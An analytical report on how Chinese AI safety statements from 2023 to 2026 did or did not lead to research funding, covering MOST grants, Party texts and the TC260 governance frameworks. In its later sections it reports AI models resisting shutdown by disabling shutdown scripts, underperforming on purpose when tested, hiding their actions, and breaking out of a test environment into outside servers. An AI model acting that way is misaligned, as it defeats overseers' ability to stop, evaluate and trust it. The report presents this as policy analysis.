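# Chinese government signals on frontier AI safety research, 2023–2025, and whether funding followed

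## How does a Chinese policy statement become a research programme?

The Communist Party and the state institutions it directs set China's artificial intelligence (AI) policy. For most of the past decade, that policy dealt with economic growth, online information and national security. Between 2023 and 2025, Party leaders, diplomats and standards bodies also began to speak of severe risks from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), and some called for monitoring, testing and research. Such public statements are signals because officials, researchers and companies can learn from them what the state wants, whether or not they are binding. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, saw the early signals as mounting evidence that China shares the worry about extreme risks, but left open what the government would do about those risks.

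Technical safety research, the scientific work of making advanced AI reliable and controllable, needs grants, staff and computing power, which a speech does not provide. A ministry has to turn the speech into a programme, publish a call for proposals and pick the winners, and the process can stall at any of those steps.

### The documents and their rank

*Creation of the Chinese Adaptive Policy Communication Corpus* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with centralised politics and decentralised administration. The Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, issue written directives, which local officials interpret and carry out. The table lists the main kinds of document in rough order of authority. The order is only rough because Party decisions steer the people who write laws and budgets, while laws give a regulator something to enforce.

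| Kind of document | Whom it binds | Can it move money? |
|---|---|---|
| Decision of the Party's Central Committee | Party bodies and, through them, ministries and provinces | Sets priorities for later budgets; rarely contains a sum |
| Readout of a Politburo study session | Nobody formally, though officials take it as guidance | Indirectly |
| Five-year plan or State Council plan | Ministries and provincial governments | Yes, by shaping budgets and creating programmes |
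| Law or ministry rule | Companies, agencies and individuals | Mostly by making companies pay for compliance |
| Technical standard | Often nobody, unless a regulator relies on it | Compliance costs only |
| Voluntary framework | Nobody | No, though it can suggest topics to funders |
| Diplomatic proposal | Nobody at home | No |

The report to the Party Congress, which meets every five years, outranks all of these. CSIS, a Washington think tank, considers it arguably the most authoritative text in the system. Central Committee decisions come out of plenums, the committee's full meetings, which take place once or twice a year and set the government's strategic direction, as Ng explains in *AI Policy in China*. The Third Plenum decision of July 2024, which includes a clause on AI safety oversight, is one example. A study session readout is a news agency's account of what the General Secretary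 told the Politburo, the Party's top leaders. It ranks lower because Chinese officials give more weight to a text that a committee has adopted than to one leader's remarks. Even so, in Webster and Loke's *Forum* on the April 2025 session, Paul Triolo described these meetings as a way for Xi Jinping to show industry and the bureaucracy what he prefers.

Five-year plans are more closely tied to funding. They shape officials' incentives, budget allocations and regulatory agendas for years, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026).

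Among lower-ranking documents, formal rank is a poor guide to practical effect. Since July 2023, a rule of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, has required developers of public chatbots and image generators to register them. *AI Safety in China* counts 302 systems registered by the end of 2024. Registration includes a test against a bank of questions, which are based on risks listed in a technical document from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. Although this document has little formal authority, it determines what a company must test before launching a product.

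Diplomatic texts can also have effects at home. The stated purpose of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* is to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi presented to other countries in October 2023. The framework is not binding either, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats its second version mainly as a record of what Chinese experts and policy advisers think.

### The two meanings of anquan

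Almost all these documents use the word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, distinguishes the two by the direction of harm, with safety covering what a system may do to its surroundings and security covering what attackers and other threats may do to the system. For example, a car's perception software can endanger people with no attacker involved because its performance has limits, and a remote attack can also compromise it. In Chinese, engineers call both *anquan* risks. Zhao would like them to keep *anquan* for safety and adopt *anbao* (安保) for security, but accepts that laws and national standards long ago established the older usage.

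Chinese leaders have for years wanted AI to be 安全、可靠、可控. The last two words mean "reliable" and "controllable", but the first can be translated as "safe" or "secure", and the choice changes the message. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) of China's national AI plan uses "safe". The same translation project used "secure, reliable, and controllable" in 2018, according to an editor's note in Webster and Loke, and specialists writing for it in 2025 used "safe" again. To an English reader, "safe" suggests a government worried that AI systems will malfunction or escape human control, while "secure" suggests worries about foreign suppliers, hackers and political stability.

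The second reading is the better one for most of the period before 2023. Sheehan judged from context that leaders who used the phrase had national security and sovereign control in mind, not technical safety. In an interview after the 2024 plenum with China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, he said that officials who spoke of AI *anquan* had mostly meant ideological security, political stability and control of content. A sense closer to the Western one, tied to catastrophic risk, had begun to appear only in the past year, he said.

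*Anquan* occurs 196 times in the Chinese policy texts analysed in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which translates it as "safety". The count measures how much officials care about *anquan*, but not whether they mean safety or security. Sheehan writes "safety/security" where the context does not make clear which is meant.

### Technical safety research and content security

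Content security, which means keeping AI output within legal and political limits, is the meaning most easily confused with technical safety. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes what it requires under a generative AI standard effective 1 November 2025. Developers must guard against 31 risks, and the first on the list are violations of "core socialist values", which include undermining national unity. They must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least monthly. One set of sample questions, produced partly by a body that helped draft the standard, treats Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity.

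A model fails such a test when it produces a forbidden sentence. Technical safety researchers look for other failures, such as a model that deceives its developers, resists correction or gives useful help with a biological weapon. Technical safety research clearly includes work on alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend), interpretability (finding out what goes on inside it) and tests for dangerous capabilities.

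A good deal of work falls in between. The clearest example is research on resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. A defence that stops users from getting a recipe for a pathogen will also stop them from getting a frank answer about Taiwan. The same is largely true of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad output, and of filtering training data. Reducing hallucination, in which a model confidently states invented facts, makes the model more reliable but has little to do with whether people can control it.

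Chinese institutions often put all of this under one heading. A 2025 report on AI "safety/security" by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), for example, covers jailbreaks, criminal misuse of open-source tools, floods of low-quality content and "value alignment lapses". Jeffrey Ding, who summarised the report in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, noticed that CAICT's own safety benchmark had narrowed. In April 2024 it included tests for a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", but the May 2025 update, which kept the same name, had results only on hallucination.

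The two fields differ more in target than in technique. Ng points out that if the CAC became worried about biological weapons, it could use its existing registration and self-assessment procedure to require tests of whether models help with them. A grant for jailbreak resistance is good evidence of technical safety funding if the call for proposals names a danger of that kind, but weak evidence if it mentions only "harmful content".

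### From the 2017 plan to grants

The clearest case of a policy signal that led to funding predates the debate on frontier risk. China's State Council addressed the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (新一代人工智能发展规划), dated 8 July 2017 and published on 20 July, to every provincial government and to its own ministries. The plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

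The plan's chapter on resources gives no funding total, and says only that public money is meant to steer investment led by the market. But the plan did order a new major science and technology project on AI. It made the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) responsible for the project and for housing the office in charge of the whole plan. Other ministries wrote follow-up plans. The industry ministry had published a three-year action plan by January 2018, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) presents as one of several documents adding detail to the larger plan. China's Ministry of Education's *高等学校人工智能创新行动计划* (2018), a plan for universities, followed on 2 April 2018.

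Funding amounts first appear one level down, in the project guidelines of China's Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST). These calls for proposals open with a statement that their purpose is to implement the 2017 plan, which explicitly links the funding to the policy. *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南* sets out 16 research tasks and 870 million yuan of central funds for the first round. *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度项目申报指南* lists 22 tasks and 560 million yuan, and the 2021 round had 21 tasks and 534 million yuan (MOST, 2021). The three rounds total 1.96 billion yuan. These are planned allocations, not actual spending, and many tasks also required applicants to contribute one or two yuan from other sources for each yuan of central funding.

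The procedure was slow. China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued the covering notice for the last of these rounds, *科技部关于发布科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2021年度项目申报指南的通知* (2021), on 6 July 2021. Applicants had at least 50 days to submit an outline of about 3,000 characters. The second step was a full proposal.

Most of the money was for capabilities and applications, including machine translation, medical imaging, chips and factory scheduling. *Anquan* was added gradually. A consultation draft for the first round, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南征求意见稿*, had a task on new neural networks that did not mention *anquan*. The final version of that task includes adversarial attacks on neural networks and the networks' *anquan*. Another task in that round, on systems that keep a human in the loop, lists avoiding "loss of control" (失控) among its aims. The phrase there refers to failures caused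 by the technology's limitations, and the task does not cover a highly capable system acting against its operators.

By 2020, China's Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) had a separate task on *anquan*, titled "AI *anquan* theory and a verification platform". It called for mathematical proofs that a network behaves as specified, automatic generation of test cases, and training methods that hold up against malicious inputs. Teams had to formally verify at least three common types of deep-learning model, with millions of parameters or more, and build a platform for rehearsing attacks and defences. This is robustness research, a branch of technical safety, but the task included nothing on alignment or dangerous capabilities. MOST did not publish the task's share of the 560 million yuan; an equal split among the 22 tasks would have given it about 25 million.

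Three years passed between the 2017 plan and the first task devoted to *anquan*, so a signal from 2024 or 2025 may still lead to grants even if none are visible yet. Projects from the 2020 round were to run for three to five years, so some of the *anquan* research under way in 2023 or 2024 may have been funded because of the 2017 plan rather than a more recent signal.

### Four questions for later signals

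The 2017 case suggests what to ask of any later statement.

1. How authoritative is it? The State Council could give its ministries orders, and at least three of them responded with documents of their own. A standards committee has no such power.

2. Does it name frontier risks? The 2017 plan hardly did. Its drafters put employment first in the near term and social ethics in the long term, with a passing reference to "robot alienation" as a subject for international study. The robustness work that MOST later paid for fits that vagueness.

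3. Does it ask for research, or for supervision? The plan's section on *anquan* is mostly about monitoring, accountability and penalties, though it also has lines on testing methods and on cybersecurity research. An order to supervise can lead to a new registration form and no new science.

4. Does it carry a budget or a responsible agency? The plan had no budget. It had an agency with a programme to run, and that was enough to produce a first call for proposals the following year.

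## What did China's leaders and diplomats ask for?

### Three statements from 2023

On 28 April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Politburo met to discuss the economy. In the readout's one sentence on AI, the Politburo called for attention to 通用人工智能, a good environment for innovation, and attention to preventing risks, which it did not specify. The Chinese term can mean "general-purpose AI" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a system that matches people at most tasks. In Webster and Loke, Kristy Loke describes the Politburo's message after ChatGPT as a call on society to balance AI development with governance.

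The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 was more detailed. It called on developers to make AI easier to explain and predict, and to always keep it under human control. It also supported testing AI according to its level of risk and developing technology for governing it. This comes close to a request for technical safety research, but the initiative was addressed to other governments, and much of it concerns sovereignty and developing countries' access to AI.

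Two weeks later, at a summit in Britain, China signed the Bletchley Declaration along with 27 other countries and the European Union. None of China's own statements that year was as direct about frontier AI. The signatories saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, through misuse or failures of control, and promised to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. A vice minister from MOST, the ministry behind the AI grants of 2018–2021, led the Chinese delegation. Because Britain had organised the summit and negotiated the text with many governments, China's signature is stronger evidence of what Beijing would accept than of what it would have written alone.

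### The Third Plenum clause

In July 2024 the Party added the subject to its own reform programme. The Third Plenum decision devotes twelve characters to it: 建立人工智能安全监管制度, or "establish an AI *anquan* supervision system". The official English version is "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The key word, 监管, means supervision or regulation. The clause does not mention research or specify which agency should build the system or what dangers it should cover.

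The AI safety clause is in the decision's part on national security, in an article on public safety that also covers disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and medicines, and biosecurity. A separate clause on managing generative AI is in the part on culture, next to measures on online content and public opinion. Having two clauses suggests that the drafters were not thinking only of content security. But the safety clause shares its sentence with cybersecurity, so its position does not prove that they had loss of control in mind.

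The official study guide for Party members, which *The Economist* described in August 2024, was blunter. It called on China to abandon unrestrained growth that sacrifices safety, and on regulators to act before harm occurs. It also said AI must always be controllable because it will affect the fate of all humanity. These points are much closer to the concerns of frontier safety researchers than the clause is, though a study guide can only explain what the Central Committee adopted, not add to it.

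After the April 2025 study session, an anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, wrote that the clause had "yet to bear any substantive fruit", apart from the launch of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

### The study session of April 2025

According to ChinaTalk, Party officials choose the lecturer for a Politburo study session and help shape the lecture to fit the leader's priorities. One professor who spoke in 2013 said he had prepared for more than three months, and there can be three dress rehearsals. The sessions usually spread views the leader already holds, but action sometimes follows. For example, the industry ministry's 2021 guidance on blockchain quoted a 2019 session.

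The Politburo's study session of 25 April 2025 was its second on AI, after one in October 2018. The official account, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), has self-reliance, applications and "orderly development" in its headline. Xi called for breakthroughs in basic theory and concentrated effort on advanced chips and foundational software. He wanted companies to lead innovation and the state to plan computing infrastructure and open up data. He also promised help through taxation, public spending, government procurement and finance, as well as AI education at every level and better career support for researchers.

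Those three passages take up ten sentences in the Chinese text, which CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* prints beside an English translation. The passage on risk takes up two. In the first, Xi said that AI brings unprecedented opportunities (前所未有, "never existed before") and unprecedented risks and challenges (前所未遇, "never met before"). In the second, he called for faster work on laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical standards. He also called for systems of "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response", so that AI would be safe, reliable and controllable.

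Xi barely connects research support with AI risk. He discusses public money and support for researchers in relation to AI in general, without reserving a share for safety. In the passage on risk, he does not ask for research. A ministry could still cite that passage to justify funding monitoring tools, since someone has to develop them, but it would have to make that connection itself.

In the 2018 readout, Xi asked officials to assess and prevent potential risks from AI and to keep it 安全、可靠、可控 (safe, reliable and controllable), a phrase he used again in 2025. He also asked for more research on AI's legal, ethical and social problems, though not for technical safety research. The 2025 text no longer included the request for research, but it added the three systems for monitoring, warning and response.

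Several specialists thought the new language important. *AI Safety in China #20*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, judged that few high-level documents had been so specific about safety mechanisms, and said the Chinese government had never before described AI's risks as unprecedented. In Webster and Loke, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called this Xi's most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns so far, and expected regulation soon. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI noted that documents of this rank usually give safety a sentence or two, but this one gave it a whole paragraph.

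Others in the same forum saw mostly continuity. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) was struck that the readout matched earlier Party messages so closely and did not mention generative AI, large language models, agents or AGI. Loke thought the main message was adoption, with China's leaders believing they can win the competition with the United States by using AI across the economy. Triolo read the passage on chips as a response to American export controls and to the fear of falling behind.

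The two readings are compatible, because the passage is specific about what the state should build but vague about what it should guard against. Wagner and Zhou found precedents for the three systems in ethics guidelines from 2021 and in the National Emergency Response Plan, which the government revised in February 2025. The wording may therefore owe as much to the way China prepares for floods and epidemics as to any theory of frontier AI. ChinaTalk also saw a resemblance to papers that CnAISDA had circulated in Paris that February, which proposed early-warning thresholds for systems that might pose catastrophic risks, though the passage itself doesn't mention catastrophe.

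Analysts also disagreed about the choice of lecturer, Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University. Concordia AI noted that he works on computer vision and pattern recognition and had rarely discussed large models in public, which suggested that the Politburo's interest was broader than frontier AI. ChinaTalk counted him among the more risk-conscious Chinese scientists, along with Gao Wen, who gave the 2018 lecture and later co-wrote a paper on security risks from AGI. Zheng's later remarks give ChinaTalk's view some support. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, three months after the session, he warned that once AI controls its own training it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He may have told the Politburo something similar in April, but the readout does not include the lecture.

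Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had also written about AI just before the session, in an essay on national security published on 15 April in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal. He wanted stronger risk assessment to keep new technologies 安全、可靠、可控 ("safe, reliable and controllable"). Concordia AI took his use of the phrase to suggest concern about loss of control. The phrase is weak evidence of that, because officials had long used it for security in general and the essay also covers espionage and Taiwan.

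### The Global AI Governance Action Plan

China's next major statement had an international audience. In July 2025 the World AI Conference released the Global AI Governance Action Plan, with 13 proposals on subjects from infrastructure to sustainability. Concordia AI lists its safety provisions:

- risk assessments, targeted countermeasures and emergency response;
- systems for testing risks, with shared platforms so that countries can recognise each other's results;
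- a global framework for sharing information about threats;
- more investment in research and development for interpretability, transparency and safety;
- ways of tracing AI services to prevent misuse;
- compliance rules and technical safety guidelines for open-source communities.

The fourth item is the most direct request for safety research funding in any Chinese statement discussed so far. It appears in the official text's article on safety governance, in a sentence that calls for more R&D spending, secure development standards, and AI that is more interpretable, transparent and safe. This links the spending to safety, but only loosely. The sentence gives no amount, and a government could satisfy it by funding work on hallucination or cybersecurity.

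It is also unclear who should do the spending. Concordia AI points out that the conference issued the plan under its own name, without a publicly identified government body to carry it out. Other parts of the plan had a clearer path to implementation. It backed two United Nations bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, and the General Assembly established both in August 2025. Many countries contributed to that decision, and it did not advance the research provision.

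Officials' speeches at the conference added little. Premier Li Qiang argued that people should always control AI, and proposed a global AI cooperation organisation with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai. The organisation's stated aims were cooperation on innovation, wider access to AI and coordinated governance. Yin Hejun, whose science ministry could have turned the research provision into a call for proposals, spoke about governance but named technological monopolies and unequal access as the main challenges. Huo Fupeng, who heads an innovation centre under China's economic planning agency, came closest to asking for research when he called for international collaboration on frontier AI safety research, but none of the three announced a programme.

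Li also repeated a phrase from the April study session, in which Xi had said that AI could be an "international public good". Singer thought the phrase echoed the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. ChinaTalk accepted that Xi may have borrowed the phrase but pointed out that its meaning had changed. The scientists had called AI *safety* a public good, because every country gains when one prevents a disaster. Xi applied the phrase to AI itself, in a passage about helping poorer countries acquire it.

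### Four questions, six statements

| Statement | How authoritative? | Frontier risks? | Research or supervision? | Budget or agency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politburo meeting, April 2023 | High, but a single sentence | None named | Neither; only "preventing risks" | No |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Diplomatic proposal | Human control, in general terms | Both | No |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Joint declaration, not binding | Catastrophic harm from the most capable models | Mainly research and shared evaluation of risks | No Chinese agency |
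| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | Highest of the six | None named | Supervision | No |
| Politburo study session, April 2025 | Guidance to officials | "Unprecedented" risks, none named | Supervision and monitoring | Fiscal support for AI in general |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Conference document | Misuse, in general terms | Both, with more research spending | No |

All the requests for safety research come from the three international texts. The Party's own texts, which carry more weight with ministries, treat safety as prevention and supervision. An official who wanted to fund alignment research could cite the Action Plan for the topic and the Third Plenum for political backing, but neither document would require anyone to approve the funding.

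Diplomats may have been freer to mention research because they had no budget to commit. Party leaders may also regard research as a detail for ministries to settle, as MOST did when it added *anquan* to its grants after 2017. It is impossible to tell from the texts which explanation is right.

### Xi's conference speech in 2026

In July 2026 Xi attended the World AI Conference, for the first time according to Concordia AI. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* translates the main passage on safety from his speech. Xi called for systems of "laws and regulations, technical monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response", and for AI that "always remains under human control". The first phrase comes almost unchanged from the 2025 study session, and the second from the 2023 initiative. He also spoke of "endogenous and derivative risks", meaning those that arise within the technology and those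 that follow from its use. TC260 had used the same terms in its 2025 framework.

The passage suggests that Xi had adopted the 2025 wording as a standard phrase and linked it to the principle of human control, but was still asking for supervision. It does not support ChinaTalk's stronger conclusion that he had raised technical AI safety "to the highest policy agenda".

Party commentators described the risks differently. On 19 July a *Qiushi* website commentary, *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), took its title from Xi's image of AI as a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. The dangers it discusses are biased algorithms, narrow information feeds, misuse of data and a widening development gap. Its most concrete commitments are to developing countries: 5,000 training places over five years and a weather-warning system for 30 countries.

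Five days later the same website published Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who will take the blame if AI gets out of control?", 2026). It opens with an incident that month in which two OpenAI models, searching for material to help them complete a cybersecurity test, broke out of the test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong quotes Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI escapes control completely, gives Yann LeCun's opposing view, and reports growing support for the view that the risk is real.

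Zhong's remedies include the same monitoring and warning systems, guardrails on frontier models, and limits on what AI agents may decide on their own. Another, improving agents' built-in safety, would require technical research. But Zhong rules out refusing to develop AI, and blames the incident partly on America's light regulation. Writing about loss of control can thus be a way to criticize a rival as well as to warn Chinese developers.

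### The *Qiushi* article on an "intelligence explosion"

The strongest language came in *Qiushi* itself. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) recounts that in mid-November 2026 the journal warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. English-speaking researchers use that term for AI systems improving themselves faster and faster. *Qiushi* used 智能爆发, which some Chinese readers take more loosely to mean an "intelligence burst", rather than 智能爆炸, the usual translation of the English term. The wording affects how closely the article follows Western theories of self-improving AI, but the article warns of a threat to human survival under either reading.

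The Party press had already raised this theme. In February, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview headlined "Better slow than sorry", in which Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences discussed the risks of superintelligence with a *People's Daily* commentator. In July, two days before Xi's speech, *Qiushi* printed *让技术永远成为人的工具* (2026) ("let technology always remain a tool of people"), a commentary under the pen name Wen Ping.

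According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan considers the November article the strongest statement on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Alternatively, the article may express only the view of *Qiushi*'s editors, with no change in policy. The journal's rank supports Sheehan's reading, since editors of the Party's leading theoretical publication are unlikely to print such a warning against the leadership's wishes. The date may matter too, because the article came out three days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen, where they discussed AI. But permission to publish is a much weaker signal than an instruction to ministries, and the article does not call for slower development.

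Other official statements that autumn also leave room for doubt. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) describes a September essay by Chen Yixin in a journal affiliated with the CAC. Chen listed six categories of AI risk, starting with political security, which included fake videos of leaders that might cause unrest. The same month, China's foreign ministry dismissed American proposals to slow frontier development as "fearmongering". Lee argues that the main tension in Chinese policy is between political control and rapid adoption, and that people who work on frontier risks have much less institutional power than the security and industrial agencies. She adds that it is fair to ask whose control Xi means when he calls for human control of AI.

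A *Qiushi* article cannot settle that argument. Xi repeated the 2025 monitoring formula in a major speech in 2026, which showed that it had become established policy language. The warning about human survival would also have to appear in a speech by Xi or a Party decision before officials could safely read it as policy.

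## What research do the AI Safety Governance Frameworks call for?

TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, published its first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and new versions in September 2025 and September 2026. These documents describe dangers from AI and possible remedies in much more detail than the leaders' speeches, but have much less authority. Only a small part of the first version concerns research.

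### Authorship and legal force

TC260 released version 1.0 of the framework on 9 September 2024, and version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. According to the CAC's announcement of version 2.0, printed in English in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, organised the drafting under the CAC's guidance, and the result is a TC260 technical document. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the document's acknowledgments include Alibaba, Huawei, universities and leading research labs.

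Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026. TC260 organised the drafting under CAC guidance, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on Xinhua's website (新华网). The notice names two other participants, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a data and technology centre, both run by the CAC. Neither announcement mentions MOST or the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's main funder of basic research.

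The frameworks are voluntary, though Chinese press coverage can make them sound more authoritative. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), published in *Science and Technology Daily*, says "the Chinese government" drafted version 2.0. That is loosely true, since the CAC supervised the work, but the State Council did not issue the text as an order to its ministries.

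All three versions share a core of principles, classes of risk, technical countermeasures, governance measures, and guidelines for the people who build and use AI. Version 1.0 has two classes of risk, inherent risks from flaws in models, data and systems, and application risks from how people use them. Version 2.0 added derivative risks, such as lost jobs and pressure on electricity supplies. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, notes that the guidelines were also rewritten. Version 1.0 had a separate list for each group, such as developers or users, while 2.0 is organized by the stages of a system's life.

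### Changes between 1.0 and 2.0

| Subject | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | The last of the ethical risks, placed in the future | Could follow a sudden leap in AI's intelligence; human control heads a new appendix |
| Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | AI could help non-experts design, make and use them | Models may already have absorbed basic weapons knowledge in training |
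| Open-source models | Mostly a benefit, as a way to secure supply chains | Defects can spread, and criminals can train malicious models |
| Risk grading | Grade systems by features, functions and uses | Three factors and five levels of risk |
| Principles | Four | A fifth, on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control |

Framework 2.0 says that developers train models on very broad data, which may include the basics of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that some systems can also look up documents while they answer. It warns that extremists could exploit both. Sheehan and Singer consider this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that modern training takes in such knowledge. They quote 2.0's remedy, which is to keep sensitive weapons data out of training sets. TC260 had already included this measure in 1.0, along with better tracing of how customers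 use AI systems.

Version 1.0 already noted that a flaw in a foundation model can pass into products built on it. Version 2.0 linked this risk to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, but its only countermeasure was to strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread. Sheehan and Singer called this countermeasure "unsatisfying".

The grading scheme is more definite in 2.0 than in 1.0, where TC260 proposed registering systems whose computing and reasoning capacities passed "a certain threshold" but gave no number. Version 2.0 grades systems from low to extremely serious, based on their level of intelligence, their application and the scale of their use. The last two factors depend on deployment, so a very capable model still in testing could receive a low grade. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026 were still in testing.

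### Loss of control, from ethics to the off switch

In version 1.0, TC260 wrote that AI might one day acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. It listed this as an ethical risk, after discrimination and disruption of the social order. To address ethical risks, it called for filtering data, checking outputs for discrimination, and equipping AI in key sectors with emergency controls. These controls might help with a system that had escaped its operators, but TC260 didn't connect them with that danger. In a separate guideline, it asked users in key sectors to keep AI under human authorisation and control.

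Framework 2.0 lists almost the same behaviours as 1.0, as quoted in Jiang (2025), *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, a *China Daily* article. It adds that AI's intelligence might make sudden "leaps" beyond what anyone expected. The proposed response changed much more. A new appendix on trustworthy AI calls for human control at critical stages of a system, so that people keep the final decision, and for AI's values to match human ones. The framework also suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for "extreme situations".

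Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance, and said the purpose of governance had moved from preventing risks in general to keeping AI under human control. Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology considered the attention to extreme risks one of the most important updates. The CAC published Wang's commentary on its website, so his praise is weak evidence of what the framework will achieve, but it does show that the regulator was happy to publicise this change.

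A circuit breaker works only if the operator notices the problem in time and the system does not interfere with the switch. Finding out whether both conditions hold for a frontier model takes technical safety research, which the appendix, as Jiang and Sheehan and Singer describe it, does not call for. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, also found no definition in Chinese literature of the failure itself, AI loss of control, and began its own from the ordinary meaning of "control". Without an agreed definition, two laboratories could test the same model and disagree about whether it had failed.

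### The requests for research

Version 1.0 has several passages that ask for research or for something close to it.

| Subject | What TC260 asks for in 1.0 | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability, as a governance measure | Research on transparency, trustworthiness and error correction in AI decisions | Nobody named |
| Explainability, as a technical countermeasure | Steady improvement in explaining and predicting what systems do | Developers, service providers and users |
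| Alignment | "Effective and reliable alignment algorithms" | Developers |
| AI-generated content | More research and development on testing technology | Developers, service providers and users |
| Testing | Regular safety tests, including simulations in isolated environments | Developers |
| Assessment | A testing system with requirements that depend on the level of risk | Nobody named |
| Talent | Training of AI safety specialists, including top talent in basic research | Schools and research institutions |
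| International governance | Study of a possible AI safety governance alliance | Nobody named |

None of these passages specifies a funder, an amount or a deadline. The first is the clearest request for technical safety research, and a grant committee could turn it into a call for proposals with little rewriting. It lists three approaches (machine learning theory, training methods and human-computer interaction), and its stated purpose is to prevent harm from unintended decisions by AI systems.

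The other passages on research are less specific. The sentence on alignment begins with bias in models and training data and ends with "value and ethical risks", so a developer could satisfy it with work on fairness or on politically acceptable answers. The testing technology for AI-generated content is meant to counter "cognitive warfare", so it is a content security measure. The passage on talent mentions basic research, but the fields where it calls for more specialists include self-driving cars, healthcare and brain-computer interfaces. Because TC260 assigned the technical countermeasures to developers, providers and users, companies would bear most of the cost of any research those measures require.

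Framework 2.0 recommends "establishing an AI safety assessment system". Sheehan and Singer single this out because the science of measuring AI risks is immature in China and elsewhere, so an effective system would need new methods as well as more testers. Geopolitechs also lists explainability, adversarial training (exposing a model to attacks so it learns to withstand them) and shared databases of risks. All of these could support technical safety research. None of the measures described by Geopolitechs, SESEC, Jiang, or Sheehan and Singer comes with a funder, a sum or a date.

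### Version 3.0 and models that resist shutdown

The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement (自我递归提升), in which models help to improve themselves and so speed up further progress. It raises the possibility that the technology's pace and direction might go beyond what humans can foresee and control. It says this needs "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕) but does not propose a research programme.

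A box in the chapter on risks cites industry reports of unexpected autonomous behaviour. According to these reports, some models refused to stop when a user told them to shut down, and rewrote or disabled the shutdown script to keep working. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done, to get a more favourable result. Models had also broken out of isolated test environments and into real outside systems to raise their scores, a description that fits the Hugging Face incident. The box names no company and reports no tests by TC260 itself.

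By this time the focus had moved far from the ethical risks of 1.0. The text now listed deception and refusal of instructions alongside hallucination as inherent risks of models, and gave poor alignment during training as one reason why safety mechanisms fail. It concluded that such behaviour makes it harder to control and interrupt AI, and to trust the results of safety tests. This can undermine two of the main remedies in 2.0, because a model that can disable a shutdown script can defeat one-click control, and a model that deliberately underperforms can pass an assessment it should fail.

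The AI Safety Governance Framework also discusses open models more concretely. Users can remove or bypass an open-source model's safety mechanisms, and its developer can't repair every copy. The framework also criticises closed models, because the company that makes one sets its safety rules alone and outsiders can hardly check them.

In the chapter on principles, TC260 explicitly calls for active study of shared guidelines for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, a task more for policy specialists than for laboratories. The governance chapter has five headings: top-level design, governance capacity, regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new products), management, and international consensus. In version 1.0, two of the ten governance measures had headings about explainability research and training specialists. Research may still fall under "governance capacity", but it no longer has its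 own heading.

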